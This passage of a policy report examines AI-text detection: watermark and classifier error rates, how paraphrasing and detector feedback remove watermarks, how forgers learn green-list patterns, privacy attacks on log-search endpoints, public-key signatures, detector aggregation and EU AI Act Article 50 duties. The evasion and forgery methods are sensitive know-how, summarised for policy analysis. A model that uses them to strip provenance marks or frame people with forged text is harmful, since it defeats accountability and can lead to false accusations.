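Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit applies to a single sample, and detectors can often use many. If 100 essays all come from the same source, either the model or people, the first beginning should appear about 60 times if it was the model and 40 times if it was people. A detector that draws the line at 50 would be right about 98% of the time. The number of independent samples needed, n, grows roughly like this:

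n ∝ (1/TV²) × ln(1/(1 − AUROC))

Halving the total variation distance (TV) therefore quadruples the number of samples the detector needs. If the model picked the first beginning 55% of the time and people picked it 45% of the time, the detector would need about 400 essays to do as well. Extra text is useless only if the two sources write exactly alike.

Both results are correct, so the error rate depends on how much text the user has. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media account, which may have hundreds of posts. A teacher may have only one essay. A longer essay helps, but its sentences aren't independent samples.

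The argument applies mainly to classifiers. A watermark adds its own difference between the model's text and everyone else's, and Sadasivan and colleagues accept that the total variation distance can then be high no matter how human the text sounds. Paraphrasing can reduce it again. The argument also doesn't apply to logs, as long as the submitted text still resembles the logged entry. When the team tested log search on 1,000 model outputs, the search recognised nearly all of them after one paraphrase and fewer than 60% after five.

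Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a different result, which is specifically about watermarks. They call a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text noticeably worse. No strong watermark can exist if two assumptions hold:

- The person trying to remove it can judge whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the prompt.
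- They can make small random changes that have a fair chance of keeping the quality, and enough such changes can lead from one good answer to almost any other.

The proof relies on the low false positive rate that any useful watermark needs. Most good answers must test negative, or the detector would constantly flag text from other sources. Someone who changes a marked answer enough, while keeping it good, will therefore probably end up with one that doesn't carry the mark. They don't need the key, and they don't have to preserve the meaning, so a student only needs another essay that would get the same grade.

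Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three watermarks, and the average detection scores fell to levels that unmarked text often reaches. For the green-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. The originals were only slightly better in quality, as judged by GPT-4.

The second assumption is more debatable. It seems realistic for essays. It fails when a prompt has only one good answer, but such an answer can't carry a watermark anyway. The first assumption gets easier to meet as models become better judges of writing. Zhang and colleagues say that, despite the theorem, weaker watermarks can still catch copied text and make cheating less convenient.

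The theorem doesn't cover logs, but similar reasoning applies. An endpoint that matched every good essay on a subject to some log entry would wrongly flag many students' work, so it must leave some good essays unmatched. One advantage of a log is that if someone rewrites the text with the same provider's model, the log also records the new version.

### Forged evidence

Forgery means making a text look as if a particular model produced it. A forger could get a student accused of cheating, or make a provider seem responsible for a racist or defamatory text. Someone could also forge a mark on their own embarrassing message and claim that AI wrote it. Srinivasan thinks people are more likely to hide a model's involvement than to fake it, which is probably right for schoolwork. But a successful forgery can do much more harm to its victim than one undetected AI-written essay does to anyone.

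The easiest way to forge an answer is to take a genuine marked one and change a name or add "not", which requires no knowledge of the key. Most of the mark survives, so the endpoint correctly reports that the model processed the text, but a reader may think the model made the altered claim. Any watermark that tolerates light editing has this weakness. A provider with a log could compare the two versions and find the altered words.

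Forging a mark on a new text is harder. Sadasivan and colleagues collected enough output from a model with a green-list watermark to estimate which words it favoured. A person using those estimates could write text that almost always scored higher than the model's own.

One defence against forgery is to make each token's score depend on more of the preceding tokens, so that a forger has far more combinations to learn. In tests by Milis and colleagues, forgers who learned from collected output succeeded with most texts when the score depended on two preceding tokens, but with at most 3% when it depended on three. However, editing destroys the mark faster when the score depends on more tokens.

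A public endpoint can make forgery easier, depending on how much it reveals. When the detector in these tests answered only yes or no, forgery succeeded about 1% of the time or less. When it revealed the score of every token, the success rate reached 79% for one watermark. A single exact score for the whole text is almost as helpful to forgers, because they can see how the score changes with each edit.

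Milis and colleagues also tested a defence that uses two keys. The model uses each key for about half of its tokens, and the provider releases only one of them. Real output should score about equally well under both. A forger who has only the public key raises only the public score, so a large gap between the scores suggests tampering. The team then simulated a forger who knew about this check and tried to keep the gap small. That forger's texts fooled the public detector 99.9% of the time and got past the private checks 45% of the time. This is a considerable improvement, but forged texts could still lead to false accusations, and the defence helps only if the provider runs the private check.

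Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee. A model's word choices can hide a digital signature that anyone can verify but only the provider can create. According to Milis and colleagues, current versions either work only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives or are impractical when the model has little choice of words.

Forging a match in a log is easier, because anyone can plant a text there. When Sadasivan and colleagues had a model paraphrase human-written texts, the originals matched the log every time. Comparing dates and refusing to attribute text that came from the prompt should both help, but neither appears to have a published success rate.

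### Classifiers and non-native writers

A watermark's false positive rate depends on the key and the threshold, while a classifier's depends on whose writing it examines. Many classifiers treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, so they tend to wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often, because those writers tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their wording more predictable.

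In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven classifiers on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test. On average, the classifiers wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written, but they made very few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. A school using these tools would have accused many honest students, most of them non-native speakers.

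Classifiers have improved much since then. The economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial ones in 2025, and the best, Pangram, had false positive and miss rates close to zero. That is better than any result above for a watermark on short text, and Pangram works without help from AI developers. But a classifier with a low average error rate can still have a high rate for one group. A 2024 paper by Gameiro and colleagues, cited by Sadasivan and colleagues, found that trained classifiers can work well on text from new models and still fail on unfamiliar kinds of human writing. A school would therefore want separate results for non-native writers before relying on a classifier.

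*Watermarks Without Verification* points out that the 2023 finding doesn't apply directly to watermarks, because a watermark detector looks for a key and ignores style. Non-native writers could still face more accusations. OpenAI raised this concern in 2024, noting that these writers rely more on AI for writing help. A positive result on a student's translated essay is technically correct, but a teacher may treat it as proof of cheating.

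### What can the results be used for?

The evidence supports using an endpoint for a first hint, such as when an editor or moderator is deciding what to check more closely. If it wrongly flags a text, someone loses a few minutes. Missed texts matter little as long as nobody treats a negative result as proof that the writer didn't use AI.

Surveys are an even better use, because a researcher can correct for errors in a total without knowing which results are wrong:

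share from the model = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose an endpoint flags 900 of 10,000 product reviews, or 9%. If it detects 80% of the model's reviews and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the model wrote about 0.08 ÷ 0.79, or 10%, of the reviews. If people's edits had lowered the detection rate to 40%, the share would be about 21%. The researcher should report a range like this, or first test the endpoint on reviews of known origin. Trends are easier to measure than exact shares if people's editing habits and the detector stay the same.

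Tamim and Khan compared three watermarks with the Daubert criteria, which US federal courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. The five criteria are whether a method is testable, has been peer reviewed, has a known error rate, has standards governing its use, and is generally accepted by experts. None of the watermarks met more than two. Their sample was small and a school isn't a court, but unknown error rates are also a problem when a school uses a watermark as proof in a disciplinary case.

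A very high watermark score on a long text can be strong evidence that a model processed it, especially if the provider has ruled out forgery. To find out whether a student broke a rule, the school still has to look at her drafts and the document's version history, and have her explain the argument in person.

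## Who should be allowed to use it?

Most people who come across a doubtful text have no special credentials. They may be parents reading a school newsletter, voters reading a leaflet, or students whose teachers have accused them of using AI. An endpoint open to anyone would help all of them, but it would also help someone who wants to pass off a model's essay as their own, because they could reword the essay and check whether the endpoint still detects it. If the endpoint searches a log, its answers may also reveal what other people have asked the model.

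### How much would open access help evaders?

Open access to a watermark endpoint probably helps evaders only a little if it gives yes-or-no answers. Milis and colleagues compared watermark removal with and without access to the detector. Machine paraphrasing usually worked even without access, and yes-or-no answers raised its success rate by only 4 to 11 percentage points. With those answers, the evader could also stop as soon as the result changed, which kept the text a little closer to the original. Showing the score of every token was far more dangerous, because paraphrasing then succeeded almost every time.

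These figures leave out the detector's effect on a nervous student, who might not risk handing in a reworded essay if she couldn't first check whether it would escape detection. A provider can keep her partly in doubt by using two keys and releasing only one. In the team's tests, a provider using both keys usually still detected texts that an attacker had edited just enough to escape the public test.

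Krishna and colleagues point out that log search gives the provider more control, because nobody else has the log needed to copy the detector and experiment with it privately. The provider can also look for users who submit successive versions of the same text. But to do so it has to store earlier queries for a while, which is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's code, under which providers delete submitted texts straight after the check.

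### Guessing what someone else asked

Suppose Maria Alvarez asks a chatbot to draft a letter telling her employer that she has epilepsy. The provider logs the reply, which includes her name and her illness. A colleague who suspects that she is ill guesses a sentence from such a letter and submits it to the endpoint. If the endpoint reports a close match, the colleague learns that someone, probably Maria, had that conversation. Security researchers call this a membership inference attack, because it shows whether a particular record belongs to a set.

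The colleague can find the illness by guessing. If he knows the other 19 words of a 20-word sentence, he can try ten illnesses in turn. With the word-overlap score, the right guess gets 1.00 and each wrong one gets 2 × 19 ÷ 40, or 0.95.

This works only if the provider has split its log into passages. Against a whole 200-word letter, the sentence would score just 2 × 20 ÷ 220, or 0.18. But splitting the log also lets a provider catch a student who copies a single paragraph, so better detection of partial copies increases the privacy risk. Storing hashes instead of readable text doesn't remove the risk, since a correct guess produces the same hash.

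A minimum length of 50 words would make guessing much harder. The colleague could still ask the same model to write the letter and submit the result, which might resemble Maria's letter. He would learn less from a match, because letters by other people with epilepsy would also resemble the one he submitted.

### What the remedies cost

Krishna and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest several remedies. One is to admit only trusted users, such as college teachers, who agree not to misuse the service. This excludes the parent, the voter and the accused student, and someone has to decide who qualifies. It also protects Maria less than it seems to, because good guesses require some knowledge of the person, and teachers know a lot about their students.

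Yes-or-no answers hide the difference between match scores of 0.95 and 1.00, so the colleague might learn that a letter exists without learning the illness. An attacker could still recover some of the detail with more queries, and honest users couldn't judge the match for themselves.

Query limits work well against someone who needs thousands of guesses, but badly against a student rewording one essay, who may need only three or four checks. They also slow down her teacher, who has four classes of 30 and would need twelve days to check all 120 essays under a limit of ten checks a day. Krishna and colleagues suggest limiting queries by internet address, but a whole school may share one address, and the student can get a different one by switching to her phone's mobile data.

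The provider could also remove private details from the log, but rare names are among the best clues for matching a reworded text. Software that deletes people's names would delete Gavrilo Princip from an essay on the First World War as well as Maria Alvarez from her letter. Krishna and colleagues also suggest encouraging users not to type in sensitive information. This is easy to do, but someone who wants a letter about her illness has to mention it.

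Another of their suggestions, differential privacy, adds randomness to the answers so that no single conversation affects them much. A setting called ε controls how much, with a smaller ε giving more privacy. If only one conversation in the log matches a text, the definition implies a limit:

detection rate ≤ e^ε × (chance of a match if that conversation were not in the log)

Differential privacy hides whether the log contains a particular text, which is what the endpoint is meant to reveal. If the chance of a false match is 1% and ε is 1, the detection rate can't exceed 2.7%. Reaching 80% requires an ε of at least 4.4, which is weak protection because a match is then 80 times as likely when the conversation exists as when it doesn't.

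### Deleted and unstored conversations

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A student could generate an essay, hand it in, and ask the provider to delete the conversation before her teacher checks. Krishna and colleagues argue that detecting AI text justifies temporarily overriding such requests. They cite the law's exceptions for freedom of expression and information, legal claims and, possibly in future, legal obligations.

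That argument looks weak for a log of everything. The exceptions apply only where keeping the data is necessary for the purpose. A provider facing a lawsuit over a particular text has a fair case for keeping the conversation that may have produced it. It is harder to argue that it needs to keep a million people's conversations in case a teacher asks about one of them. The exception for legal obligations doesn't help much either, as long as EU rules leave logging optional. If a provider honours every deletion request, its log will miss some of the people most determined to avoid detection.

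Business customers with zero data retention contracts also keep their text out of the log. They have good reason to want this, because a rival could otherwise use the endpoint to test guesses about a merger against a logged draft of the announcement. But it makes coverage unequal, since a student on a free plan leaves a record while an employee using a company account may not. A watermark avoids both this inequality and the conflict with deletion rights.

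### Publishing the records

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed letting search engines index conversations with free models. Anyone could then read the models' answers without having to guess them. The Federation concedes that even with personal details removed and the prompts hidden, readers might infer some of the prompts and, from those, identify the user.

Suppose one conversation contains advice for a Chilean nurse moving to Ohio, a comparison of schools for a deaf child, and a draft complaint about a night-shift supervisor. The nurse's colleagues would recognise her even without names. Two of the memo's safeguards, shuffling the answers and removing neighbourhood names, would not prevent this. Publishing each answer on its own page would help more, and would hardly affect a search for matching passages.

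The memo would let people request removal, much as they can ask search engines to remove a result. But the nurse would first have to find out that the record exists, and by then someone may have copied it.

Making the records public unless users opt out wouldn't solve the problem of consent. Most people would probably never change the setting, so the index would mostly contain conversations whose owners hadn't thought about whether to make them public. The people the index was supposed to catch could also opt out.

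### Who sees the text being checked?

Checking a text normally means handing it to the provider. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues) gives the example of someone who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of their medical records but doesn't want to share the summary. A journalist with a leaked document has a similar problem, especially if the document is about the provider.

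They also point out a conflict of interest. If a family sues over dangerous medical advice that they say came from a chatbot, a positive result could cost the provider a lot of money, and the provider alone holds the log and the key. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a log could help a provider prove its innocence, but the court would have to trust that the log was complete.

*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark test that addresses both problems. The test uses a green list based on the two preceding tokens.

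1. The provider publishes a signed record that commits it to one key and one test.
2. The user's software turns each group of three tokens into a number, disguises it by raising it to a random power, and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider raises the disguised number to a power set by its secret key. It returns the result with a proof that it used the right key.
4. The user's software undoes the disguise. The resulting number shows whether the token is green, and the software counts the green tokens itself.

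In a toy version, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 23. Suppose a group of tokens becomes the number 3. The software picks a random power, 4, computes 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12, and sends 12 to the provider. The provider's key is 5, so it computes 12⁵, which leaves 18, and returns 18. Raising a number to the power 3 undoes the power 4 here, so the software computes 18³, which leaves 13. 3⁵ also leaves 13, so this is the answer the provider would have given if it had seen the original number. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work backwards to the text or the key.

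The provider learns how many groups of tokens the user checked but not what they were. It can refuse to answer, but it can't pass off a false answer as a true one. An exam board that has the text and the record of the exchange can later recheck the result without the provider's help.

With the false positive rate set at 1 in 100,000, the test recognised 93.6% of marked texts at 100 tokens and 99.4% at 200. Six of a million unmarked texts tested positive, slightly fewer than the ten expected. Paraphrasing badly weakened the mark. Marking also lowered the model's accuracy from 81% to 78% on school maths problems and from 55% to 50% on programming tasks.

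The privacy also makes abuse harder to stop. The user learns the colour of every token, the kind of detail that helps forgers most, and the provider can't see whether someone is submitting the same text repeatedly. Luan and colleagues designed the system for organisations checking documents they already hold, and it suits them better than the general public. The system can't show whether the provider marked all the text it promised to mark.

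### Watermarks that anyone can check

Anyone can check a publicly detectable watermark without asking the provider. Publishing the key to an ordinary watermark would let anyone write text that carries the mark. Fairoze and colleagues avoid this by hiding a digital signature in the text. The provider creates the signature with its private key, and anyone can check it with the public key.

The model writes the opening of the text as usual. The software hashes this opening and signs the hash, which gives a signature of 328 zeros and ones in the team's basic setting. The model then writes a few more characters, and the software hashes those. If the hash gives the next digit of the signature, the software keeps the characters. If not, the model tries again. About half of all attempts succeed. This continues until the text contains the whole signature. To check a text, a program reads the digits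 back from the hashes and tests whether they form a valid signature of the opening.

When the model has no real choice of words, the hash may give the wrong digit. The scheme can tolerate a few wrong digits because it uses an error-correcting code, which adds spare digits so that a program can repair mistakes.

False positives should practically never occur, because they would require someone to forge a signature. But the text must be long enough to hold a signature, and the teacher's 300-word essay is too short. One signature took up about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) in the team's more compact settings and about 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) in another.

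The signature is also easy to destroy, as Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge. Each hash depends on the text before it as well as the latest characters, so changing one word can spoil many later digits.

The watermark's effect on writing quality is less clear. Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate 250 passages for each setting and found no clear loss. But the average scores were only 27 to 40 out of 100, even for unmarked text, so the test may have been too crude to detect a loss. Luan and colleagues, who were promoting a rival system, found that the same kind of watermark cut accuracy on the maths problems from 81% to about 1%. Exact answers are the hardest case for any watermark, but that is still a very large drop.

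Two later designs try to make public checking less fragile. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) divides the text into blocks and hides a signature of each block in the next. The signature still works if someone has replaced a small part of the block, but nobody can attach it to a very different text. The checker can also recover most of the original wording, so a teacher could see what a student had changed. The paper offers mathematical proofs but no tests on a real model, and it covers only replacements, since adding or deleting words would shift the blocks.

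*DHMark* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has the provider sign a short code in a public register instead of putting the long signature in the text. Each token counts as a vote on what the code is. The detector needs only enough of the votes to match a registered code, so it can tolerate some damage to the text. At 500 tokens, it recognised every unedited text and 80% of texts with a tenth of their tokens deleted at random. At 2,000 tokens, it recognised 29 of 30 texts with the same damage.

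These results are promising, but the test was small. None of the 90 texts that should have failed was accepted, but a sample of that size can't rule out a false positive rate of 3%. More importantly, the prototype uses a placeholder for the part that should let anyone read the votes without being able to forge them. The experiment shows that the voting survives edits, but it can't show that the public can safely check it until someone builds that part.

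### Open, tiered or vetted access?

| Access | Who can check | What they can see | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | A yes-or-no answer, or "too short to test" | Evaders can check their rewording |
| Tiered | Anyone, with extra access for approved users | A simple answer for the public; scores and log search for approved users | Someone has to decide who gets more |
| Vetted | Approved users only | Potentially the full result | Most readers can't check anything |
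| Public key | Anyone, without asking the provider | Whether a valid signature is present | Works only on long, nearly unedited text |

Tiered access seems best for a provider that watermarks its text. The public would get yes-or-no answers, which help evaders a little and forgers hardly at all. Researchers who need to combine results from many texts would get scores under an agreement and a query limit suited to their work. Anthropic's private preview is stricter than this evidence seems to require, although a company might reasonably start with a small group to find mistakes.

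The case for vetting users is strong for log search, because its mistakes and misuse can expose people who have nothing to do with the text. A provider should also require a minimum text length, restrict searches to whole weeks, and record who searched but not the text they submitted.

Vetting still excludes a student who wants to challenge a result. The provider could let her repeat her school's check, using the hash in the school's signed result to confirm that she submitted the same essay. She could then test the evidence against her without being able to search for anyone else's conversations.

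## How can one query cover many developers?

A student accused of using Claude knows which company to ask, but a teacher checking essays usually doesn't, because each essay could come from any of dozens of models. Each endpoint recognises only its own provider's text, so the teacher would have to run 2,400 checks to test 120 essays against 20 providers.

Open-weight models make the list much longer. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its output with their own key. A reader would have to try a hundred detectors to check for one model. The model's developer couldn't help, because it wouldn't have the keys. Hof couldn't get a clear count of the companies that host open models, but guesses there are hundreds. Two public lists overlapped by only about half, and both left out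 smaller hosts that Hof knew of.

### One page that asks every detector

Knott and colleagues proposed an aggregator, a tool that sends a text to the detectors for all commonly used models and combines the results. It would leave out obscure models, but they expected a few companies to have most of the users at any time. It also wouldn't need a detector for every app, since most apps run on models from a few developers, whose detectors should also work on the apps' output.

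That last point holds only if the app's text carries a mark or is logged. Rijo reported that OpenAI leaves watermarking off for businesses that use its models through its API, unless they switch it on. An essay-writing app built on those models may therefore produce text that OpenAI's detector can't recognise.

Knott and colleagues suggest that a company, a non-profit, an international regulator or the AI developers could run the aggregator. The developers have the expertise and could use the tool to filter their own training data, but they have a conflict of interest in disputes about their own chatbots. A regulator would be an awkward choice for a journalist checking a leaked government document. A university or other non-profit would probably worry users least, but it would need funding.

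### Twenty chances of a false alarm

Suppose the teacher's 120 students all wrote their own essays, and an aggregator checks each essay with 20 detectors. If each detector has a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given essay is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

She would see about 22 false accusations instead of one. Keeping the total at 1% means limiting each test to about 0.05%, as with a provider with 20 keys of its own.

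The table shows estimates of how much this lowers the detection rate. They are based on the rates Rijo reported for OpenAI's watermark, 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, and assume every provider's detector is equally good.

| Detectors asked | Human texts flagged at least once, at 1% each | Rate each needs for 1% overall | Detected at 200 tokens | Detected at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 80% | 95% |
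| 5 | 5% | 0.2% | 61% | 86% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.05% | 45% | 75% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 29% | 60% |

The estimate uses a bell curve for scores, with the same spread for marked and unmarked text. A 1% false positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the chance average. Marked texts must average 3.17 standard deviations above chance to be caught 80% of the time. With 20 detectors the threshold rises to 3.29, so slightly more than half of the marked texts are missed. Real marked texts probably vary more, because some subjects give the model more choice of words, and this would make the loss smaller. If their scores were spread twice as widely, detection at 200 tokens would fall to 64% instead of 45%.

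An aggregator can catch more AI text by allowing some providers' detectors a higher false positive rate than others. Suppose one company's model wrote 60% of the AI essays that the teacher sees. The aggregator could allow that company's detector a false positive rate of 0.5% and divide the remaining 0.5% among the other 19 detectors. By the same estimate, it would catch 72% of that company's 200-token texts and 38% of the others, or 59% overall.

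If each endpoint only answers yes or no at a fixed 1% false positive rate, the aggregator can't make the test stricter afterwards. Exact scores would let it do so, but they would also help forgers. A reasonable compromise is to let the aggregator choose a false positive rate from a short list and get a yes or no at that rate.

The false-match rates of log searches don't add up in the same way, because their errors overlap. A student's good answer to a standard homework question may resemble entries in several companies' logs. Fewer than 18% of students would then get a false match, but some would get three or four, and their teacher might mistake these for independent confirmation.

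### Four ways to connect the detectors

The European Commission's voluntary code requires providers that sign it to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can choose one or more of four routes.

With a **standard interface**, every provider would accept queries and return results in the same format, so anyone could build an aggregator. For plain text, the software usually can't tell which provider to ask, so it would send the essay to all of them. Watermark tests are quick enough for this. The providers would share only the format, not their keys, but each would receive the text, so the user would have to trust all 20 to delete it and answer honestly. The code encourages providers to accept a disguised version of a text where feasible. The test that Luan and colleagues designed does this, though the user's software would have to repeat the exchange with each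 provider.

Even with a common format, the teacher would still need permission to use the detectors. The code lets providers limit text detectors to verified experts for now, so a school that Anthropic has approved might still have to apply to OpenAI. A useful interface would need a shared way to verify who is asking and a list of detectors. The code encourages signatories to add their detectors to any public registry that someone creates.

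A readable signpost in the text would indicate which detector to use. A photograph can carry this information in its file, but copied text needs another method. A visible line such as "written with Claude" is easy to delete. Invisible characters would survive some copying, but a simple program can remove them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses them in its watermark, according to Rijo's report on OpenAI and Simons's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026).

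The remaining option is a second watermark with a public key, whose only message is the provider's number. Seven bits would be enough for Hof's hundred hosts, since 2⁷ is 128. Someone would have to assign the numbers, but the software would send the essay to just one company. False alarms wouldn't accumulate across detectors either, because even if the software read a meaningless number in a human-written essay, it would query only one detector.

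However, the signpost leaves fewer tokens for the provider's own watermark. If it used half the tokens in a 200-token text, the watermark would have only 100, and by the estimate above the provider's detector would recognise about 47% of such texts. That is hardly better than querying 20 detectors, though clearly better than querying a hundred. Some signposts would also be misread, which would lower the rate further. Because the key is public, anyone could erase the signpost or make it point to the wrong company. The aggregator could then try all the other detectors, but it would need the stricter threshold again.

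An earlier draft of the code would have made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for images, audio and video, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The final version, published on 10 June 2026, makes it only one of the options.

A consortium of providers could run a **shared detector**, a single service that holds every member's key or runs every member's detection program. Under the code, it must be open to any other signatory, including small companies. The teacher would send her essay to one place, and the consortium could set the thresholds for all the tests together.

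Members would have to trust the operator with their keys. Hof points out that someone with a key can work out the fewest changes needed to remove the watermark, and can also put the watermark on human writing. After a key leaks, neither a positive nor a negative result means much. A break-in at the consortium could leak every member's key at once. The consortium would then have to publish the date of the leak, so that people could still rely on results for texts they can show are older.

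Members could instead all use one key, so each query would need only one test and false alarms would not accumulate. But the result would show only that some member's model processed the text. Every member would also need the key to mark its output, and a leak seems much more likely with 20 companies holding it. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* combines shared and separate marks, which would be a compromise, but this leaves fewer tokens for each purpose.

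The code also accepts any other solution that connects signatories about as well. For example, a watermark supplier could run a detector for all its customers. Google is doing something like this for media other than text. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reported the public launch on 7 October 2026, and OpenAI already puts Google's SynthID mark on its images. The detector will also cover Apple's models "soon", according to *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* (Romero, 2026).

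The same arrangement is technically possible for text from Gemini and Claude, which both use versions of SynthID-Text. One program could test a text with Google's key and then with Anthropic's. OpenAI uses its own design, textGrain, but Rijo reported that the company plans to release the technology as open source, so an outside operator could in principle run that test too. Anthropic would have to give its key to whoever ran the service. If Google ran it, a competitor would be able to forge Claude's watermark, so an independent operator would be more attractive.

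Companies have so far shown more willingness than results, at least for text. According to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*, the code had around 190 signatories by the end of July 2026. It has separate sections for organisations that provide AI systems and those that use them, so many of the 190 may have no detector to connect. OpenAI supports common standards but has written that making provenance methods reliable and interoperable "still requires significant work". On 2 December, two months before the deadline, Byrne reported that big technology companies were struggling to let people check text at all.

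### Models that anyone can run

An aggregator can query only existing detectors, and none exists for an open-weight model that someone runs privately with the watermark switched off.

Knott and colleagues hoped that licences would help. Most open models are modified versions of a few well-known ones, so if the developers of those few included detection and their licences required everyone to keep it, the requirement would pass to the modified versions. This might work on an identifiable hosting company with paying customers, but it is hard to enforce against anyone else, because unmarked text doesn't show whose copy of the model produced it. The code requires even less of developers of open-source models. They need only mention in their documentation that users shouldn't remove marks from metadata, and copied text has no metadata.

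They also suggested making the marking code hard to remove by obfuscating it, which means scrambling it so that people can't easily understand or change it. But users can load the weights into other software that doesn't add a watermark. Giving everyone the marking program also leaks the key inside it, unless the obfuscation hides the key too.

A more promising idea is to put the mark into the weights, so that the model favours certain words whatever software runs it. Researchers have tried this on two small models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B. To get the detection rate down to 50%, the strongest attack they considered had to reduce the text's quality score to zero out of 100. They also proved that nobody can remove the mark without lowering quality, but the proof assumes that the attacker has limited knowledge of good text. Real attackers have plenty of good text and can train the model further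 on it, as users of open models often do for ordinary reasons. Marking future models also wouldn't help detect text from the unmarked ones that people have already downloaded.

Duties on hosts look like the most practical remedy, because a host controls the software that applies the watermark. Cost is a weak excuse for not using one, since The Decoder reported that Google's text watermark is free to download from GitHub and Hugging Face. The code encourages developers to supply marking that hosts can easily use, and it lets a small host rely on someone else's detector. If a signatory with its own detector closes down without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities. They could then still check its old text, but the public couldn't.

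A developer could also issue the hosts' keys itself, so that readers wouldn't have to send a hundred separate queries. It would compute each key by hashing a secret master key together with the host's name. Its endpoint could then test a text against all the keys, and a key leaked by one host wouldn't expose the others. But the endpoint would still be running a hundred tests, with the loss of detection shown in the table, unless the hosts also used a common mark.

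Someone has to find the hosts before enforcing a duty on them, and Hof couldn't count them. Knott and colleagues expect services with many users to be visible to the authorities, but small groups, such as state-sponsored propagandists, to be much harder to find. The duty also wouldn't affect a student who runs a model on her own laptop, because no other company is involved.

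## What does the law require now?

A law on AI-generated text can require a visible label, such as "written by AI", or a hidden mark that software can find, such as a watermark. It can also require a detector so that people can check for the mark themselves. The table shows what the main rules require for text as of December 2026. The COPIED Act is a bill in the US Congress, not a law.

| Rules | Visible label on text | Hidden mark in text | Detector for text |
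|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only on some published text | Yes | Yes, but providers may limit it to experts for now |
| California's AI Transparency Act | No | No | No |
| China's labelling measures | Yes, for many services | In the file's metadata | No |
| COPIED Act | No | Only if the user wants one | No |

In the EU, the duty to label AI-generated text visibly falls on publishers, not AI providers. Anyone who publishes such text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore print an AI-written article without a label if its editor has checked it. The article should still carry the provider's hidden mark, so a reader with access to the right detector might still learn that AI wrote it.

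### One paragraph of the AI Act

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The quoted wording is current and comes from the European Commission's *Article 50*.

The paragraph doesn't mention a web page, a programming interface or the public, so a lot depends on what "detectable" means. The most detailed interpretation is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. The guidelines treat marking and detection as two duties, and a provider must fulfil both. People who may come across the text must have some means of detecting the mark that gives a result a person can read. A company that watermarked its model's text but let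 nobody test for the watermark would not comply.

Article 50 also requires that people get this information no later than their first exposure to the content. A teacher can't get it from a hidden mark before she starts reading. The Commission therefore treats "first exposure" as the moment when someone who wants to check a text opens the detector. That is a strained reading, but a literal one would make hidden marks useless for this purpose.

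The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Article means. A provider could still argue that "detectable" only means detection is possible. The argument looks weak because the Article requires that people actually receive the information, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

The duty falls on the provider of the AI system. The system is the product people use, and its provider may not be the company that developed the model inside it. If a small company builds an essay-writing app on OpenAI's model and sells it under its own name, the small company must make sure the essays carry a mark. It can use OpenAI's watermark and detector, but it remains responsible for the result. The duty applies even if the company is based outside the EU, as long as it offers the app there.

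Article 50(2) applies to open-source systems, but a developer that publishes only a model's weights probably falls outside it, because weights without software aren't yet a system. A student who runs those weights on her own laptop isn't offering a product to anyone. The law therefore does little about the privately run models that an aggregator can't check.

### Which text needs a mark?

Article 50(2) doesn't apply when a system only helps with "standard editing" or doesn't substantially change the user's text or its meaning. The European Commission's guidelines describe standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. This is how they would apply to some common requests:

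| Request | Mark required? |
|---|---|
| Write an essay | Yes |
| Summarise an article | Yes |
| Rewrite a draft, changing its style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Translate an essay | No |
| Correct grammar and spelling | No |
| Change the formatting | No |
| Transcribe a conversation | No |

The exemption depends on what the system did to a particular text, so the same chatbot may have to mark one reply but not the next. Mixed text isn't exempt just because a person wrote part of it.

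"Minor stylistic polishing" needs no mark, but a material change to a text's style can go beyond standard editing. If someone asks a chatbot to make a cover letter sound more confident, whether the result needs a mark probably depends on how much the chatbot changes. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment.

Several kinds of output fall outside the duty. The European Commission's answers to common questions list source code, short strings of characters, and messages between machines that no person sees. The guidelines also exclude comments in code and the reasoning that an AI agent writes for itself between steps. Providers therefore don't have to mark code, where watermarks tend to be weak.

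Companies can also leave some internal documents unmarked, such as a maintenance report for a factory's engineers. This applies only if the output is strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals reads it, and safeguards keep it inside the organisation. A chatbot for the general public can't qualify. A separate exemption covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime.

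### How good does the detector have to be?

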